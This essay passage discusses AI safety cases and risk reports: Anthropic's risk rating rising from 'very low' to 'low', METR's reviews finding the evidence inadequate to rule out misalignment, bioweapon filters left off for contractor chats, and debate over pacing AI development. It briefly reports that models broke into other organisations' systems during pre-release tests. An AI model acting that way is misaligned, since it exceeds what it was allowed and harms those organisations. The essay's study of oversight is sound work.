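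Safeguards can also fail because nobody has switched them on. Anthropic uses automatic filters to block help with biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes the August report's disclosure that these filters did not cover the contractors' chats from May 2025 to April 2026. Running more tests of how well a filter works gives a developer no confidence that it is running everywhere it should be.

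### Why "very low" became "low"

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) called the risk from misaligned models "very low, but not fully negligible". In another report, Anthropic rated the risk as very low but higher than for earlier models. The rating was still "very low" in February 2026 and rose to "low" in August.

Anthropic raised the rating to "low" because its confidence in its claims had fallen, not because its main estimate of the risk had changed. It thought the claims still pointed to a very low risk.

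Less confidence can be a good reason to report a higher risk. Suppose the best estimate of the chance of catastrophe is one in 10,000, but the chance is one in 100 if the argument behind that estimate is wrong. With 99% confidence in the argument, the overall chance is about one in 5,000. With 90% confidence, it is about one in 900.

Mowshowitz agrees with the higher rating and adds that Anthropic could hardly have chosen a lower one. The report separately rates the risk that someone deliberately engineers a misaligned model as "low". The overall risk can't be lower than one of the risks it includes, so an overall rating of "very low" would have contradicted that rating.

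Readers who see only the one-word rating "low" can't tell whether it changed because Anthropic found a new danger or because it lost confidence in an old argument. A new danger needs new safeguards, while lost confidence may need only better evidence. Anthropic could have shown which had happened by publishing its estimate and its confidence separately.

### What METR accepted and what it did not

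METR, the independent evaluator, reviewed this part of the August report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote that their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models had limited capabilities rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

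Their last doubt greatly weakens the report as evidence. Suppose a reader starts out 80% sure that the risk is low, and Anthropic's methods produce a "low" rating 95% of the time when it is. If the methods also produce a "low" rating 80% of the time when the risk is high, the report should raise the reader's confidence only to 83%. If that figure is 5% instead of 80%, the reader's confidence should rise to almost 99%.

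METR's reason for agreeing will also get weaker. If the models were safe mainly because they were not capable enough to do serious harm, a more capable model will need a different argument. The same is true of DeepMind's inability case.

The review also has limits. Jurkovic and colleagues called it "relatively lightweight" and based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Some examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic also had the right to veto the review. It didn't redact anything, and METR did not change its conclusions, but a developer with a veto could block publication of a less favorable review.

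METR had much better access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026). Anthropic shared a private version of the Risk Report and extensive other data, and METR could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

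A developer that assumes the worst until it can rule out a crossing would therefore already have to act. METR (2026) had reviewed the same section of the February report and found that Anthropic's evidence did not adequately support its "very low" rating. METR later published an updated review that accounted for changes it expected Anthropic to make.

### Whether to rely on safety cases at all

In its September 2026 guidelines, OpenAI called safety cases "an aspirational north star". It thinks developers should have to produce structured safety documents, ideally full safety cases, before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. The early guidelines cover technical safeguards, how staff run the training and how incidents are investigated. Applying them during training makes sense because OpenAI's and Anthropic's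 models have broken into other organisations' systems during tests, before release.

Other researchers think it is a mistake to make AI progress depend on safety cases now. *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026), published by the research group AI Futures Project, argues against requiring developers to convince outside auditors that a model is safe and to stop development until they have answered the auditors' concerns.

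Westover argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable of doing great harm is safe. Auditors would therefore have to rely on unprincipled judgements while under heavy pressure to let development continue. The likely result is that companies carry on as before, but with auditors' approval. Auditors could also treat companies differently for reasons unrelated to safety.

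Westover also argues that safety cases would be the wrong tool even if auditors had a perfect test for dangerous releases. Someone could steal a model, or the methods for building it, before any release. And a company that promises to stop once things become dangerous may be unable to stop quickly enough, or there may be no time left for governments to agree on a common response.

Supporters of safety cases can answer some of these criticisms. OpenAI's guidelines apply before release, which at least partly answers the complaint that safety cases come too late. Barrett and colleagues agree that very high confidence may be out of reach, but they found that looking for flaws makes a case better. For example, the small outside team that reviewed DeepMind's argument found a serious weakness in it, which the team could do only because DeepMind had published the argument.

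Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disputes the pessimism more directly. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, quotes his view that AI can be built safely and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Lifland replies that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, and that researchers are more than a year or two away from knowing with high confidence how to align AI that far exceeds human abilities.

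If nobody can make a compelling safety case, a strict auditor would refuse to approve dangerous models, and the system would work as intended. Westover predicts that auditors won't be strict. Leniency is easier to hide when the required confidence is unstated. For example, given METR's October review, Anthropic's August report would pass if auditors asked only for a best guess that the risk was low, but would fail if they asked for enough evidence to rule out misalignment confidently. Auditors who had to state the required confidence as a number beforehand could still be too lenient, but outsiders would be able to see it.

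OpenAI has since proposed that developers agree on a series of capability limits and show that their safeguards are adequate before passing each one. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the limits would change as confidence in safety improved. The proposal does not specify where the limits should be or how a developer would show that its safeguards were adequate.

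Westover wants researchers to develop a science of risk assessment but, rather than wait for it, would slow AI progress with rules that don't require a judgement about each model. One option is to ban developers from using any model less than six months old for AI research. Such a rule is easy to check and hard to evade by argument. If customers used the model for office tasks during those six months, the delay would also reveal any high error rate, but almost nothing about the chance of a catastrophe.
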